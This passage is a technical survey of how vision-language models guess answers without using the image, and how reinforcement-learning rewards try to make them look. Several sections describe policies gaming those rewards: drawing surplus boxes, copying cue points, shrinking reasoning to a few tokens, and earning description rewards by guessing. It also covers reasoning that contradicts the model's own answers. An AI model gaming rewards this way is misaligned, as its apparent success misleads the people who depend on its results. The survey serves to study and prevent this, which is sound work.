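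| Mismatched image | A photograph from another question replaces it | The number of bikes in the new photograph |
| Altered detail | An editor removes one bike from the photograph | "4" |
| Misleading caption | The photograph stays, and the prompt adds "This is an image with two bikes" | "5" |

Accuracy on blank images estimates *b*. High accuracy shows that the questions can be answered from the text, but not that the model ignored the real images when it had them. Someone who knows that bananas are usually yellow may still look at the one in the picture. The accuracy may also come from a habit of repeating the same answer rather than from knowledge. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) traced many no-image scores to models that always gave the same answer, which happened to match a frequent label. On a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, Gemma4-31B scored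 100% without any images.

A small gap between the two accuracies has more than one explanation. On one task in the same study, the gap was zero because all three models scored 0 both with and without the image; they could not do the task. On other tasks, removing the image lowered accuracy by up to 60 percentage points, so an average over a whole benchmark can hide large differences between kinds of question. *SurgCheck* (2026), a test of questions about surgical images, found such differences within a single fine-tuned model. The model could use cues in the wording instead of the image to answer questions about the surgeon's action and its target. On two kinds of question that need spatial or compositional reasoning, it did better with the image, even after the researchers had reworded the questions to reduce the cues (F1 scores of 20.3 and 16.5), than with the original text alone (11.1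 and 6.4).

The grey rectangle used in the blank test is unlike normal inputs and may trigger unusual behaviour. A mismatched image avoids this problem, but an unchanged answer is hard to interpret because the same answer may be right for both images. If "yes" and "no" are equally common and the two images are unrelated, a model that always answers correctly will change its answer only half the time. A changed answer doesn't prove that the model read the image carefully either, since any new input can change the answer when the model gave two answers about equal probability.

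Altering a detail makes the result interpretable, because the experimenter knows the new right answer. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) uses this idea in its visual-hacking score, which measures how far a model's answers stay the same after a change to the video that should alter the correct answer. A bad score is strong evidence that the model isn't using the relevant detail, but a good score applies only to the kinds of detail that the experimenter altered. Each edit also needs checking, since a badly erased bicycle may leave a shape that a careful viewer would still count.

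When a caption contradicts the image, the model's answer shows which one it follows. A model that repeats the caption may have read the image correctly but given the text more weight, as a person might. A model that does not repeat the caption may be relying on a strong prior, such as that refrigerators are white, rather than on the photograph.

### Medical questions with the wrong images

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. One had no medical training. Another was trained with RLVR on text-only medical questions, and the third was trained with RLVR on PMC-VQA, a dataset of medical questions with images. The test used 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks. Each model answered every question three times, with the real image, a grey image, and a random image from the same benchmark.

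The main measures are

$$\mathrm{VRS} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{real}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{shuffled}}, \qquad \mathrm{BD} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{real}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{blank}}, \qquad \mathrm{IS} = P(a_{\mathrm{real}} \ne a_{\mathrm{shuffled}})$$

The visual reliance score (VRS) is the drop in accuracy when the model gets a mismatched image, and the blank drop (BD) is the drop when it gets a grey one. Image sensitivity (IS) is the share of answers that change under a mismatched image, whether or not they were right. The results below are for two of the benchmarks. VQA-RAD contains radiology questions, and PMC-VQA covers many kinds of medical image.

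| Benchmark and model | Real image | Blank | Mismatched | VRS | IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD, no medical training | 54% | 44% | 45% | 0.09 | 43% |
| VQA-RAD, text-only RLVR | 63% | 51% | 49% | 0.14 | 42% |
| VQA-RAD, image-text RLVR | 63% | 44% | 46% | 0.17 | 29% |
| PMC-VQA, no medical training | 50% | 29% | 25% | 0.25 | 63% |
| PMC-VQA, text-only RLVR | 44% | 30% | 25% | 0.19 | 65% |
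| PMC-VQA, image-text RLVR | 57% | 48% | 44% | 0.13 | 55% |

On VQA-RAD, RLVR with images and RLVR on text alone both reached 63% accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two models. When the images were replaced with blanks, the text-only model's accuracy fell to 51%, which is 81% of its original score. Zafar and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model exploits shortcuts in the text. However, the model without medical training also kept 81% of its score, falling from 54% to 44%, so the figure reflects the benchmark more than the effect of training.

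The image-text model's image sensitivity on VQA-RAD fell from 43% before training to 29% after. Zafar and colleagues call this a collapse, but their other measures allow a milder reading. VRS is the share of questions on which the correct image turns a wrong answer into a right one, minus the share on which it turns a right answer into a wrong one. If every changed answer also moved between right and wrong, as happens with yes-or-no questions, the published figures imply that the correct image helped the untrained model on 26 questions and harmed it on 17. It helped the image-text model on 23 and harmed it on 6. On this calculation, sensitivity fell mostly because there were fewer harmful changes. The image-text model also had the largest VRS and the largest blank drop of the three models on this benchmark.

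The PMC-VQA results are clearer evidence that training can reward guessing. Image-text RLVR raised accuracy by 7 points with the real image but by 19 points with a blank one, so the image's contribution, *a* − *b*, fell from 21 points to 9. The model was trained on PMC-VQA, so it probably learned which answers are more often correct in that dataset.

These samples are small. With 100 questions, an accuracy of 63% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±9 points. On PathVQA, a pathology benchmark, the text-only model scored 56% with the correct images and 65% with the wrong ones, but the interval for its VRS of −0.09 runs from −0.21 to 0.05, which is compatible with no effect. The fall in image sensitivity from 48.2% to 39.8% over all 400 questions is less likely to be due to chance, because the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of 3.5 points if the two models' results are treated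 as independent.

Zafar and colleagues also measured how often a model's reasoning describes the image when its answer doesn't depend on it. A detector used words such as "shows", "left" or "irregular" to flag responses that contained a new visual claim. Their hallucinated visual reasoning rate is the share of all responses that contain such a claim and give the same answer when the image is swapped for a mismatched one. It was 38% for the untrained model, 40% after text-only RLVR and 43% after image-text RLVR. The team's own summary, Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, describes these figures as a share of visual claims, but the paper's formula divides by all responses. Among responses with a visual claim, the rates ranged from 53% to 61%.

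"Hallucinated" is a strong word for this measure, because the claim may be true of the real image and the answer may be right for both images. The paper's example of an abdominal scan is more convincing. For the question "Is the liver normal?", the experimenters replaced the scan with a chest X-ray. The image-text model answered that it could not reach a definitive judgement from a chest X-ray. The text-only model's answer included the caveat that a chest X-ray gives no detailed view of the liver, but still described the liver's size and shape as normal.

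### Misleading captions and false reasoning

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, changed the text and left the images alone. The tests mainly covered counting and spatial relations, and used five models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. For each question, a program chose a wrong answer and wrote a caption supporting it, such as "This is an image with five chairs." In a second test, the false statement appeared at the start of the model's own reasoning, and the model had to continue from there.

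Both changes lowered accuracy substantially. The caption "This is an image." left accuracy almost unchanged, and a caption that contained the right answer raised it, so the models were responding to what the caption said and not just to the presence of extra text. Adding "But I could be wrong" to a false caption recovered some of the loss, but adding a disclaimer to a true caption lowered accuracy, so the models weren't reliably checking either caption against the image.

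The researchers also gave models 9,602 object descriptions and asked them to draw a box around the object described in each. The false text placed the object on the opposite side of the image. The table shows how much the overlap between the model's box and the correct box fell, relative to normal.

| Model | Fall with a false caption | Fall with false reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the starting model | 6% | Not tested |
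| VLAA-Thinker | 6% | 22% |
| Vision-R1 | 13% | 11% |
| SpaceR | 39% | 80% |
| Video-R1 | 52% | 19% |

None of the four RL-tuned models in the table was clearly more robust than the starting model, and two were much less so. With a false caption, 70% of Video-R1's boxes moved in the direction the caption indicated. But extra training doesn't always reduce robustness. InternVL3-8B, a model from another family, had a fall of 20%, while a version with further training in spatial reasoning had a fall of only 2%. The study's commercial models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy on the question-answering tests than the open ones.

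Robust answers sometimes came with false reasoning. In a question about the location of some yellow apples, the false reasoning placed them at the top of the image. SpaceR continued the argument, concluded that the apples were at the top, and then correctly answered "bottom right". Such contradictions were less common with false captions, but even then about 10% to 15% of outputs combined a right answer with reasoning that didn't support it. A language model made these judgements, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 91.8% of the 600 examples checked.

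In Zhao and colleagues' training runs, GRPO with a reward for correct answers raised accuracy, but the reasoning and the answer generally agreed less often. They then modified 40% of the counting and spatial questions by adding true and false captions and true and false openings to the reasoning. Training on this mixture brought accuracy under false captions close to normal, although false reasoning still misled the models more. The agreement between reasoning and answer still declined. Results also varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between choices of training data, so anyone repeating the experiment needs several runs.

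### Losing sight of the image during long reasoning

A model may use the image at the start of its reasoning and rely on its own text later. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) call this visual forgetting. They interrupted three reasoning models at different points in their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off and sometimes fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, accuracy ended more than 2% below its peak, which cancelled almost all the benefit of reasoning.

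The researchers then used GPT-5 to classify the errors of one model, Vision-R1. It classified 55.23% as perception errors, such as misreading a chart, and 33.05% as logic errors. Perception errors that stopping earlier would have corrected made up 32.35%, apparently of all errors, or about 59% of perception errors. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is generous, because an error counted as recoverable if the model gave the right answer at any earlier stop. On multiple-choice questions, several stops also give the model several chances to guess correctly.

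Two further results support the explanation. In an example from a mathematics benchmark, the model's attention to the image, meaning the weight it gives the image when producing each word, fell to almost nothing as the reasoning continued. Showing the image again at four points in the reasoning raised average accuracy by around 1.5%. This gain is better evidence than the fall in attention, because attention is only a rough guide to what influences an answer, but it is modest compared with the share of errors that seemed recoverable.

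Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they suppressed the reasoning altogether. SpaceR's accuracy on questions that require several steps rose from 54.4% to 60.5%, but most of the other changes they measured were small and included both gains and losses. Long reasoning therefore doesn't always harm perception. Tian and colleagues later trained a model with an additional reward for checking visual claims during its reasoning, which is one kind of reward for using the image.

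### Filtering out questions that need no image

Tests on a finished model come too late to change what it learned. A designer can instead remove guessable questions before training, which lowers *b* and leaves more of the reward for looking. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, keep a question *q* about an image *I*, with reference answer *a*, only if a filter model *M* satisfies

$$M(q,I) = a \quad \text{and} \quad M(q) \ne a$$

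A question is kept only if a model answers it correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. The first condition removes many questions with bad reference answers, and the second removes questions the model can answer from the text alone. In CapRL, a large model wrote five multiple-choice questions per image, and a 3-billion-parameter model filtered them to save compute. About 75,000 images had at least one question left after filtering. CapRL uses these questions to score captions, but the rule works equally well for training a policy to answer questions.

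A single attempt without the image is a noisy test. If a question is kept whenever the model answers it wrong, one that the model guesses correctly 60% of the time is kept with a probability of 0.4. Requiring four wrong answers in four attempts lowers that probability to 0.4⁴, or about 0.026. But repeated attempts also remove more questions that do depend on the image, because the model can guess their answers by chance. With four options and random guesses, such a question is kept after four attempts with a probability of only 0.75⁴, or about 0.32.

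Xing and colleagues made four attempts at each question, shuffled the options each time, and used thresholds instead of requiring every attempt without the image to fail. The following calculation shows why that is sensible. It assumes that attempts are independent, that half the questions can be guessed correctly 60% of the time, and that the other half depend on the image. It allows at most one right answer in four attempts without the image, which is an illustrative limit, not CapRL's published threshold.

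| Condition without the image | Guessable questions kept | Image-dependent questions kept | Guessable share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on one attempt | 40% | 75% | 35% |
| Wrong on all four attempts | 2.6% | 32% | 7% |
| Right at most once in four | 18% | 74% | 20% |

Allowing one lucky guess in four attempts keeps almost as many good questions as testing with a single attempt, but only about half as many bad ones. The strictest rule, which allows no correct guesses, gives the cleanest data but discards two thirds of the good questions, so it makes sense only if new questions are easy to generate. Free-form questions avoid much of this trade-off because their answers are hard to guess at random.

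Xing and colleagues tested whether filtering helps by training one captioning model on 20,000 examples whose questions had passed the filter and another on 20,000 whose questions had failed it. The second did 1.1% worse on average. They attribute the small difference to their strict filter, which also rejected questions with little or no leakage. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) gives some evidence that image-dependent questions are good training material. Without the image, open models' accuracy on its generated questions fell to the level that text alone allows. GRPO training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on all four versions of the questions and on a separate set that the reward had not targeted.

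The filter's mistakes depend on the model that runs it. A small model fails on difficult questions even with the image, so the filter discards questions that a stronger policy could learn from. It also keeps questions that only a more knowledgeable model could guess without the image. Running the filter with the policy itself reduces both problems at the start of training, but the policy then changes. On PMC-VQA, accuracy with blank images rose from 29% before image-text RLVR to 48% afterwards, so many questions that the policy could not guess at first would have become guessable.

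Checking questions one at a time also misses patterns across the dataset. If the answer to most of the remaining counting questions is 3, an untrained model may fail each of them without the image, but a policy can learn to answer "3" within a few hundred steps. Training a second copy of the policy on grey canvases instead of the images, as in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, would expose such a pattern. This requires another training run, but a short run on a sample of the data may be enough to show whether the reward rises without the images.

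## Rewarding visual evidence as well as the answer

Filtering removes questions that a policy can answer by guessing, but the reward for the remaining questions still depends only on the final answer. A designer can add a second reward for evidence that the policy used the image. The verifier might check where the policy located an object, whether its description contains enough to answer the question, how strongly the image affected its answer, or whether it can answer simpler questions about visible facts. These checks reduce the reward for a lucky guess, but a policy can satisfy each of them, at least in part, without reading the detail needed to answer the question.

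### Overlap between boxes

If annotators have drawn boxes around objects, a verifier can compare the policy's boxes with theirs. Visual-RFT uses the usual measure, intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the annotated box around a bicycle is 200 pixels wide and 100 high, and the policy draws a box of the same size 50 pixels too far to the right. The boxes overlap in 150 × 100 = 15,000 square pixels and together cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 15,000 = 25,000, so the IoU is 0.6.

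In Visual-RFT, Liu and colleagues use the reward

$$R = R_{\mathrm{IoU}} + R_{\mathrm{conf}} + R_{\mathrm{format}}$$

The verifier tries to match each predicted box with an annotated one. It sets a box's IoU to 0 if the box has no match or the overlap is below a threshold. *R*_IoU is the average IoU over the predicted boxes. The policy also outputs a confidence *c* between 0 and 1 for each box. *R*_conf is the average over the boxes of *c* if the box has a match and 1 − *c* if it doesn't. *R*_format checks the layout.

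Liu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 65 object categories from COCO and tested it on 15 others. Its mean average precision (mAP, the standard detection metric) rose from 9.8 to 31.3. On 13 rare categories from another dataset, LVIS, mAP rose from 2.7 to 20.7. The model had evidently learned something about locating objects that applied beyond the training categories.

The formula still rewards some boxes that a model could produce without looking at the image. A box in a random place with a stated confidence of 0 gets nothing for overlap but the full 1 point for confidence. The shifted bicycle box, with a confidence of 0.9, gets only half a point more. Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle, so a guessed box can overlap much of the object. If an object fills the central 80% of an image's width and height, a box around the whole image has an IoU of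 0.64.

The average over predicted boxes also ignores objects the policy missed. Using mAP as the reward would count them, but *VLM-R1* (2025), a report on reinforcement learning for vision-language models, found that the policy then drew too many boxes, indiscriminately, to gain reward, and its benchmark results got worse. Adding a reward called odLength suppressed the extra boxes, and the policy began to reason about whether an object was present before drawing a box.

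Average precision, as usually computed, ranks boxes by confidence and averages the precision at each point where another object is found. To illustrate the incentive, suppose an image contains two bicycles and every box is either perfect or completely wrong.

| Policy's boxes, in order of confidence | Average precision | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|
| One bicycle | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Both bicycles | 1.00 | 1.00 |
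| One bicycle, nine wrong boxes, the other bicycle | 0.59 | 0.18 |

Adding ten boxes to the first answer raises average precision even though nine of them are wrong, because one happens to cover the second bicycle. Average IoU falls sharply when wrong boxes are added, but it gives the same full score whether the answer finds one bicycle or both.

### Sets of points

*PointRL* (Su, Cao and colleagues, 2026) penalises both missed objects and surplus predictions. The policy answers instructions such as "Point to all the bowls" with a list of coordinates, and the verifier compares these with annotated regions that the policy never receives. A point inside a region scores 1. The score for a point outside falls with distance and is capped at 0.35 to 0.70, depending on how reliable the annotation is. The verifier then pairs points with targets one to one to maximise the total score *M*.

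For *n* points and *m* targets, with the weights that Su and colleagues chose, the main part of the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{M}{n} + \frac{M}{m}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{M}{m}\,S_{\mathrm{cnt}}\,S_{\mathrm{dup}}$$

Surplus points lower *M*/*n*, and missed targets lower the coverage measure, *M*/*m*. The count term *S*_cnt is exp(−1.2(*n* − *m*)/*m*) when there are too many points and exp(−3(*m* − *n*)/*m*) when there are too few, so a shortfall lowers the score more than a surplus of the same size. The duplicate term *S*_dup is 1 minus the share of pairs of points within 5 pixels of each other.

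The next table shows this reward for a photograph of five bicycles, assuming that wrong points are far from any bicycle. It omits the extra caps that training applies to severe count errors and repeated points.

| Policy's points | Reward |
|---|---|
| Five, one on each bicycle | 1.00 |
| Six, of which five are right | 0.85 |
| Four, all right | 0.67 |
| Ten, of which five are right | 0.53 |
| One, which is right | 0.31 |
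| Five in the same place on one bicycle | 0.10 |

With 1,647 training examples, this method raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on Point-Bench, a pointing benchmark with 982 test questions, from 56.11% to 65.58%. Training with a reward for location alone gave 60.18%, and rewarding both location and coverage gave 62.42%. The full reward scored 3.16 points higher than that, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. Su and colleagues evaluated one checkpoint per configuration and don't claim that the differences between rewards are statistically significant.

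The experiments also didn't test the count and duplicate terms separately. On counting questions, where an answer is correct only if the number of points is right and every point hits a target, the location reward alone raised accuracy from 47.45% to 59.18%, and the full reward raised it to 60.71%. But every run, including the one with the location reward alone, capped the reward for severe count errors, so these figures don't show how much counting would improve without any penalty for a wrong number of points.

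Some instructions include a point as a cue, as in "Point to the face of the person that the current point is on." A policy could copy the cue's coordinates without looking for the face. PointRL caps the main reward at 0.25 if a predicted point is close to the cue and no point hits a target. Copying still receives the full reward when the cue lies on the target, and it can also be reinforced when every other rollout in the group scores below the cap.

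### A description that has to suffice

Boxes and points need annotations, and many visual facts have no obvious location. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition*, check the policy's own description instead. Their method, Vision-SR1, has the policy first write down everything in the image that is needed to answer the question, then reason and answer. In a second pass, the same model receives the question and the description but not the image. The total reward is

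$$R = R_{\mathrm{visual}} + R_{\mathrm{ans}} + \alpha R_{\mathrm{fmt}}$$

where *R*_ans is 1 if the answer from the first pass is right, *R*_visual is 1 if the answer from the second pass is right, and *R*_fmt scores the format with a weight α of at most 1. No external model or annotated description is required.

Li and colleagues trained models with the description reward on about 47,000 questions and compared them with models rewarded only for correct answers on the same questions. The description reward raised the average score across eight benchmarks from 57.4 to 58.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 50.6 to 52.9 for the 3-billion-parameter model. The larger model gained 3.2 points on VisNumBench, which tests visual number sense, but lost 2.7 on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual abilities.

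The second pass shows only that this reader could answer correctly from the description, not that the description is true. A description of the burning kitchen from earlier could correctly mention the white refrigerator and add a second person who isn't there. If the question is about the refrigerator's colour, the reward doesn't penalise the invented person. Even "an ordinary kitchen" could pass, because the reader might guess "white" from what refrigerators usually look like.

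A policy can also earn the new reward by guessing. If it ignores every image, it earns *b*, its accuracy without the image, from the first pass, and it can earn about *b* from the second by writing the guessed answer into the description. If *b* is 0.6, the total is about 1.2 out of a possible 2, the same 60% as before. The description reward discourages guessing only if the questions are hard to guess, so filtering is still necessary. Another precaution would be to withhold *R*_visual when the reader can answer correctly without the description.

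### Sensitivity to the image

VES-RFT rewards the image's effect on the model's uncertainty. As the *Supplementary Materials for VES-RFT* explain, the method compares the model's predictions for the same question with and without the image. If *Z* is the decision to be made (yes or no, for instance), *x* the text and *v* the image, the signal is the fall in entropy

$$\Delta H = H(Z \mid x) - H(Z \mid x, v)$$

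Entropy measures uncertainty. For a yes-or-no decision it is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The reward for a rollout is

$$R = R_{\mathrm{verif}} + \lambda R_{\mathrm{ves}}$$

where *R*_verif checks correctness, *R*_ves is a shaped version of the entropy fall, and λ is 1 in the main experiments.

The correctness term is necessary because an image can make a model more certain of a wrong answer. The next table applies the entropy formula to four invented cases.

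| What happens when the model receives the image | Probability of the right answer without it | With it | Fall in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reads the image correctly | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| It misreads the image | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| The image confirms what it expected | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| The image makes it doubt a wrong expectation | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.68 |

The first two cases give the same signal although one answer is right and the other wrong. In the last case, the image moves the model toward the right answer, but the signal is negative because the model becomes less certain. Sensitivity measures how much the image mattered, and a model can depend heavily on an image it misinterprets.

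On POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, VES-RFT raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 82.04% to 86.96% and that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 84.84% to 88.93%. These comparisons use the models before this training as the baseline, so they don't separate the effect of the sensitivity reward from that of the correctness reward. Accuracy is a safer measure than F1 here because the original Qwen model's published F1 score of 70.86 is hard to reconcile with its accuracy, which implies an F1 of at least 82 on a balanced set of questions.

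A policy could increase the drop in entropy either by reading the image better or by becoming less certain without it, and the formula alone doesn't distinguish the two. The formula also doesn't show which part of the image mattered, so a model that infers a bicycle from a cycle path can show as large a drop as one that sees the bicycle.

### Sensitivity to one region

*Evidence-RL* (2026) makes the test local. Its method, Counterfactual Evidence Disentanglement (CED), replaces the model's internal representation of one region with the average of its surroundings and measures the effect on the answer. For an answer *y*, image *I*, question *q* and region Ω, the sensitivity is

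$$s(\Omega) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid I, q) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid I_{\setminus\Omega}, q)$$

If removing the bicycles lowers the probability of "5" from 0.8 to 0.2, the sensitivity is ln 4, or 1.39. If removing a patch of road leaves it at 0.8, the sensitivity is 0. CED compares a region that probably contains the evidence with three other regions of similar size:

$$m = \tanh\left(\frac{s_{\mathrm{ev}} - \mathrm{mean}(s_{\mathrm{non}})}{\mathrm{std}(s_{\mathrm{non}}) + \epsilon}\right)$$

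The evidence margin *m* is positive if the answer depends more on the proposed evidence region than on the other regions. Because there are only three other regions, the standard deviation is a rough estimate. The proposed region comes from COCO's object annotations, so nobody has to mark the evidence for each question.

The training reward is

$$R = R_{\mathrm{ans}}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\tanh\frac{m}{0.2}\right) + 0.1\,m$$

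If *R*_ans is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a right answer earns 0.90 when the margin *m* is 0.2, 0.50 when *m* is 0, and 0.10 when *m* is −0.2. A wrong answer with the largest possible margin also earns 0.10. A right answer usually earns more than a wrong one, but it can earn less if its margin is sufficiently negative.

The most informative experiment trained Qwen3.5-9B twice on the same 15,314 examples, once with CED and once with a reward for correctness alone. The model's average over nine benchmarks was about 62.5 before training, 73.80 after CED and 61.22 after correctness-only training. The gap between the two trained models probably overstates how much the evidence reward contributes to grounding, because correctness-only training seems to have damaged the model more generally. It lowered the score on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, from 66.21 to 36.00.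 On three other models, CED raised the average by 1.33 to 5.94 points over the starting model.

The signal responds to the image. Replacing the proposed evidence with a random object's box reduced the average margin from 0.268 to 0.015. Removing the proposed evidence had more effect than removing other regions in 63.4% of counting examples with normal images, compared with 40.4% with blank images. Even with normal images, more than a third of the comparisons did not show this effect.

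CED also changes which groups of rollouts contribute to training. In the diagnostics, about 95% of groups had identical rewards when the reward measured only correctness, compared with about 4% when it included the evidence term. The evidence term gives GRPO a training signal even when every answer is right, but it can also magnify noise. If four right answers receive a reward of 0.90 and four receive 0.91, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of −1 and +1, even if the 0.01 difference is unreliable.

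A policy can exploit such a reward. When a variant of CED averaged the margin over the whole reasoning text, the policy learned to leave out connecting words with low margins, until its reasoning on counting questions averaged 3.6 tokens. This variant had a higher training reward than the standard version, which scores only the final answer, but a slightly lower average benchmark gain (10.60 points versus 11.34).

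Scoring the final answer avoids that exploit but leaves a less obvious one. If the question is how many wheels a car has, removing the car from the image lowers the probability of "4" whether the model counted the wheels or recognised a car and assumed it had four. This is because an object-sized region contains both the evidence and the cue for the guess. CED's gains on FREAK, a benchmark of images that contradict common expectations, suggest that training did reduce such guessing. For example, the trained model correctly reported three tyres on a rickshaw where three other models answered two.

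The same training can stop a model from using background knowledge when it should. Some ScienceQA questions come with a blank placeholder image, including one that asks for the mass of a cement truck and offers 20 tons, 20 pounds and 20 ounces as options. Before CED training, the model chose the right option. Afterward, it answered that it couldn't tell from the image, which is reasonable if the task is to report what is visible but unhelpful if the user wants an answer.

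### A checklist of visual facts

*Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Qiu et al., 2025) begins with an error analysis on WeMath, a benchmark of visual mathematics problems. Ordinary GRPO training substantially reduced reasoning errors but barely changed the number of perception errors. The paper's method, PEARL, therefore tests perception separately. For each training question, GPT-4.1 writes a checklist of simpler questions about the visual facts needed to solve it, such as a label, a count or a geometric relation. The answers are short enough to check with rules.

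The policy answers the checklist in one set of rollouts and the original question in another. Let *P* be the average share of checklist answers that are right. If *P* is 0, PEARL skips the reasoning rollouts for that question. Otherwise it multiplies their advantages by a weight:

$$A_r \leftarrow A_r \cdot \min(P,\ 0.5)$$

The policy also learns from the checklist directly. If *J* is the GRPO objective and *A*_p is the advantage of a checklist rollout, the complete objective is

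$$J_{\mathrm{dual}} = J(A_r) + 0.1\,J(A_p)$$

The weight must be applied after GRPO normalises the rewards, because multiplying every reward in a group by the same number beforehand would also multiply the standard deviation, and the number would cancel out.

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary GRPO averaged 44.2 over six reasoning benchmarks. Adding the checklist reward raised this to 45.8, changing the data filtering and removing the drift penalty raised it to 46.7, and adding the gate and weight together raised it to 47.9. Zhang and colleagues also tried longer checklists based on detailed image descriptions, but these averaged only 45.5. More visual questions didn't help if they were less closely related to the problem.

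PAPO rewards a model for behaving differently on the original image and on a corrupted one. In the same comparison, its GRPO version averaged 45.8, better than ordinary GRPO. When *Evidence-RL* trained Qwen3.5-9B with PAPO, the model's reasoning became repetitive and it averaged 41.07 on a different set of benchmarks. A reward for whole-image sensitivity that works on one model may therefore be unstable on another.

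PEARL's gate is easy to pass by guessing. With four checklist questions and five rollouts, one right answer out of twenty opens it, although the weight is then only 0.05. A policy that guesses each answer correctly 30% of the time, independently, has a probability of only 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, of getting all twenty wrong. The average weight for this policy is close to 0.3, which is 60% of the maximum. The filter from the previous section could remove checklist questions that are easy to guess without the image.

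### A gate or a bonus

An evidence check can add to the reward for a correct answer or decide whether the answer earns any reward. Suppose a group has four rollouts, one for each combination of correct or incorrect answer and correct or incorrect evidence. With a bonus, a correct answer earns 1 and correct evidence adds 0.5. With a strict gate, a rollout earns 1 only if both are correct. The table shows the GRPO advantages, and its last column applies PEARL's weight, assuming half of the separate checklist answers were correct.

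| Rollout | Answer only | Bonus | Strict gate | PEARL's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right evidence | +1.00 | +1.34 | +1.73 | +0.50 |
| Right answer, wrong evidence | +1.00 | +0.45 | −0.58 | +0.50 |
| Wrong answer, right evidence | −1.00 | −0.45 | −0.58 | −0.50 |
| Wrong answer, wrong evidence | −1.00 | −1.34 | −0.58 | −0.50 |

The bonus still makes the guess in the second row more likely, though less so than the supported answer, while the strict gate makes the guess less likely. PEARL applies one weight to the whole group, so it treats the two right answers identically. It can reduce learning from questions whose images the policy reads poorly, but it can't distinguish a lucky guess from a supported answer to the same question.

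The strict gate works less well when the task is hard. If the first rollout also got everything wrong, the gate would give all four rollouts a reward of 0, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. The bonus would give the rollout with the right evidence but a wrong answer an advantage of +0.30, which could help the policy learn to find the right evidence before it can solve the problem. However, it would give +1.51 to the rollout that guessed the right answer.

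The size of the bonus also affects how responses rank. Vision-SR1 gives equal weight to the answer and the description, so a wrong answer with a sufficient description earns as much as a right answer with an insufficient one. Li and colleagues found that this weighting can still improve a model, but scoring the two responses equally is questionable if users mainly need the final answer.

Before training, *Evidence-RL* scored a model's outputs with both an added evidence term and its gated reward. Measured bias toward one answer on yes-or-no questions was 0.075 with the added term and 0.015 with the gated reward. The gated reward also handled yes-or-no questions separately, so the gate may not explain the whole difference.

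A strict gate makes sense only if the evidence check is reliable, because each false rejection also cancels the reward for a right answer. With a bonus, the rollout loses 0.5 for the same error but keeps the 1 for its answer. False acceptances are a problem for both designs, and a crude evidence check can be worse than none. Yao and colleagues found that a keyword-based check increased hacking.

### Whether the evidence produced the answer

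A policy can pass these checks with good evidence even if it reached its answer in another way. For example, it might guess "5" when asked to count bicycles and then point correctly to all five. The points show that it can locate the bicycles, but not that it counted them to answer the question. Similarly, a sufficient description doesn't show that the policy used it to answer, because in Vision-SR1's first pass the policy still has the image and can answer without the description.

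PEARL separates the evidence from the answer even further by testing them in different rollouts. Zhang and colleagues found that policies solved more problems when they answered more of the checklist correctly, and took this as support for the idea that perception and reasoning are linked. But a clear diagram makes both tasks easier, so scores on both could rise together even if the policy never used the checklist facts in its reasoning.

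CED comes closest to a causal test because it changes the model's input and measures the effect on the answer. It shows that the answer's probability depends on a region chosen from the annotations, but not that the model used the feature it cited in that region or that its stated reasoning led to the answer.

Testing whether the answer depends on the cited evidence would require changing that evidence. An experimenter could alter "five bicycles" to "four bicycles" in the policy's description, let the policy continue from there, and see whether the answer changes to "4". To check the link to the image, the experimenter could remove a bicycle from the photograph and see whether both the description and the answer change. A policy can fail the first test even when its answer is right, as in Zhao and colleagues' example of the yellow apples, where the answer contradicted the reasoning before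 it.

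## Scoring a whole caption with one number

A request for a description has no checkable answer, unlike the questions and instructions used for the rewards so far. The simplest reward for a caption is a single number for the whole text. Researchers have calculated it from the words the caption shares with human-written ones, from its similarity to the image, and from a vision-language model's rating.

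### Overlap with reference captions

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, set out to measure how closely a caption matches what most people write about an image. Their metric splits each caption into n-grams, sequences of one to four words, and gives more weight to those that are rare across the dataset, so "bicycle" counts for more than "a". For a caption *c* and *m* reference captions *s*₁ to *s*_m, the score for n-grams of length *n* is

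$$\mathrm{CIDEr}_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\|g^n(c)\|\,\|g^n(s_j)\|}$$

where *gⁿ* is the vector of n-gram weights. Each term is 1 if the two captions have the same n-grams in the same proportions, and 0 if they share none. The final score is the average over the four lengths.

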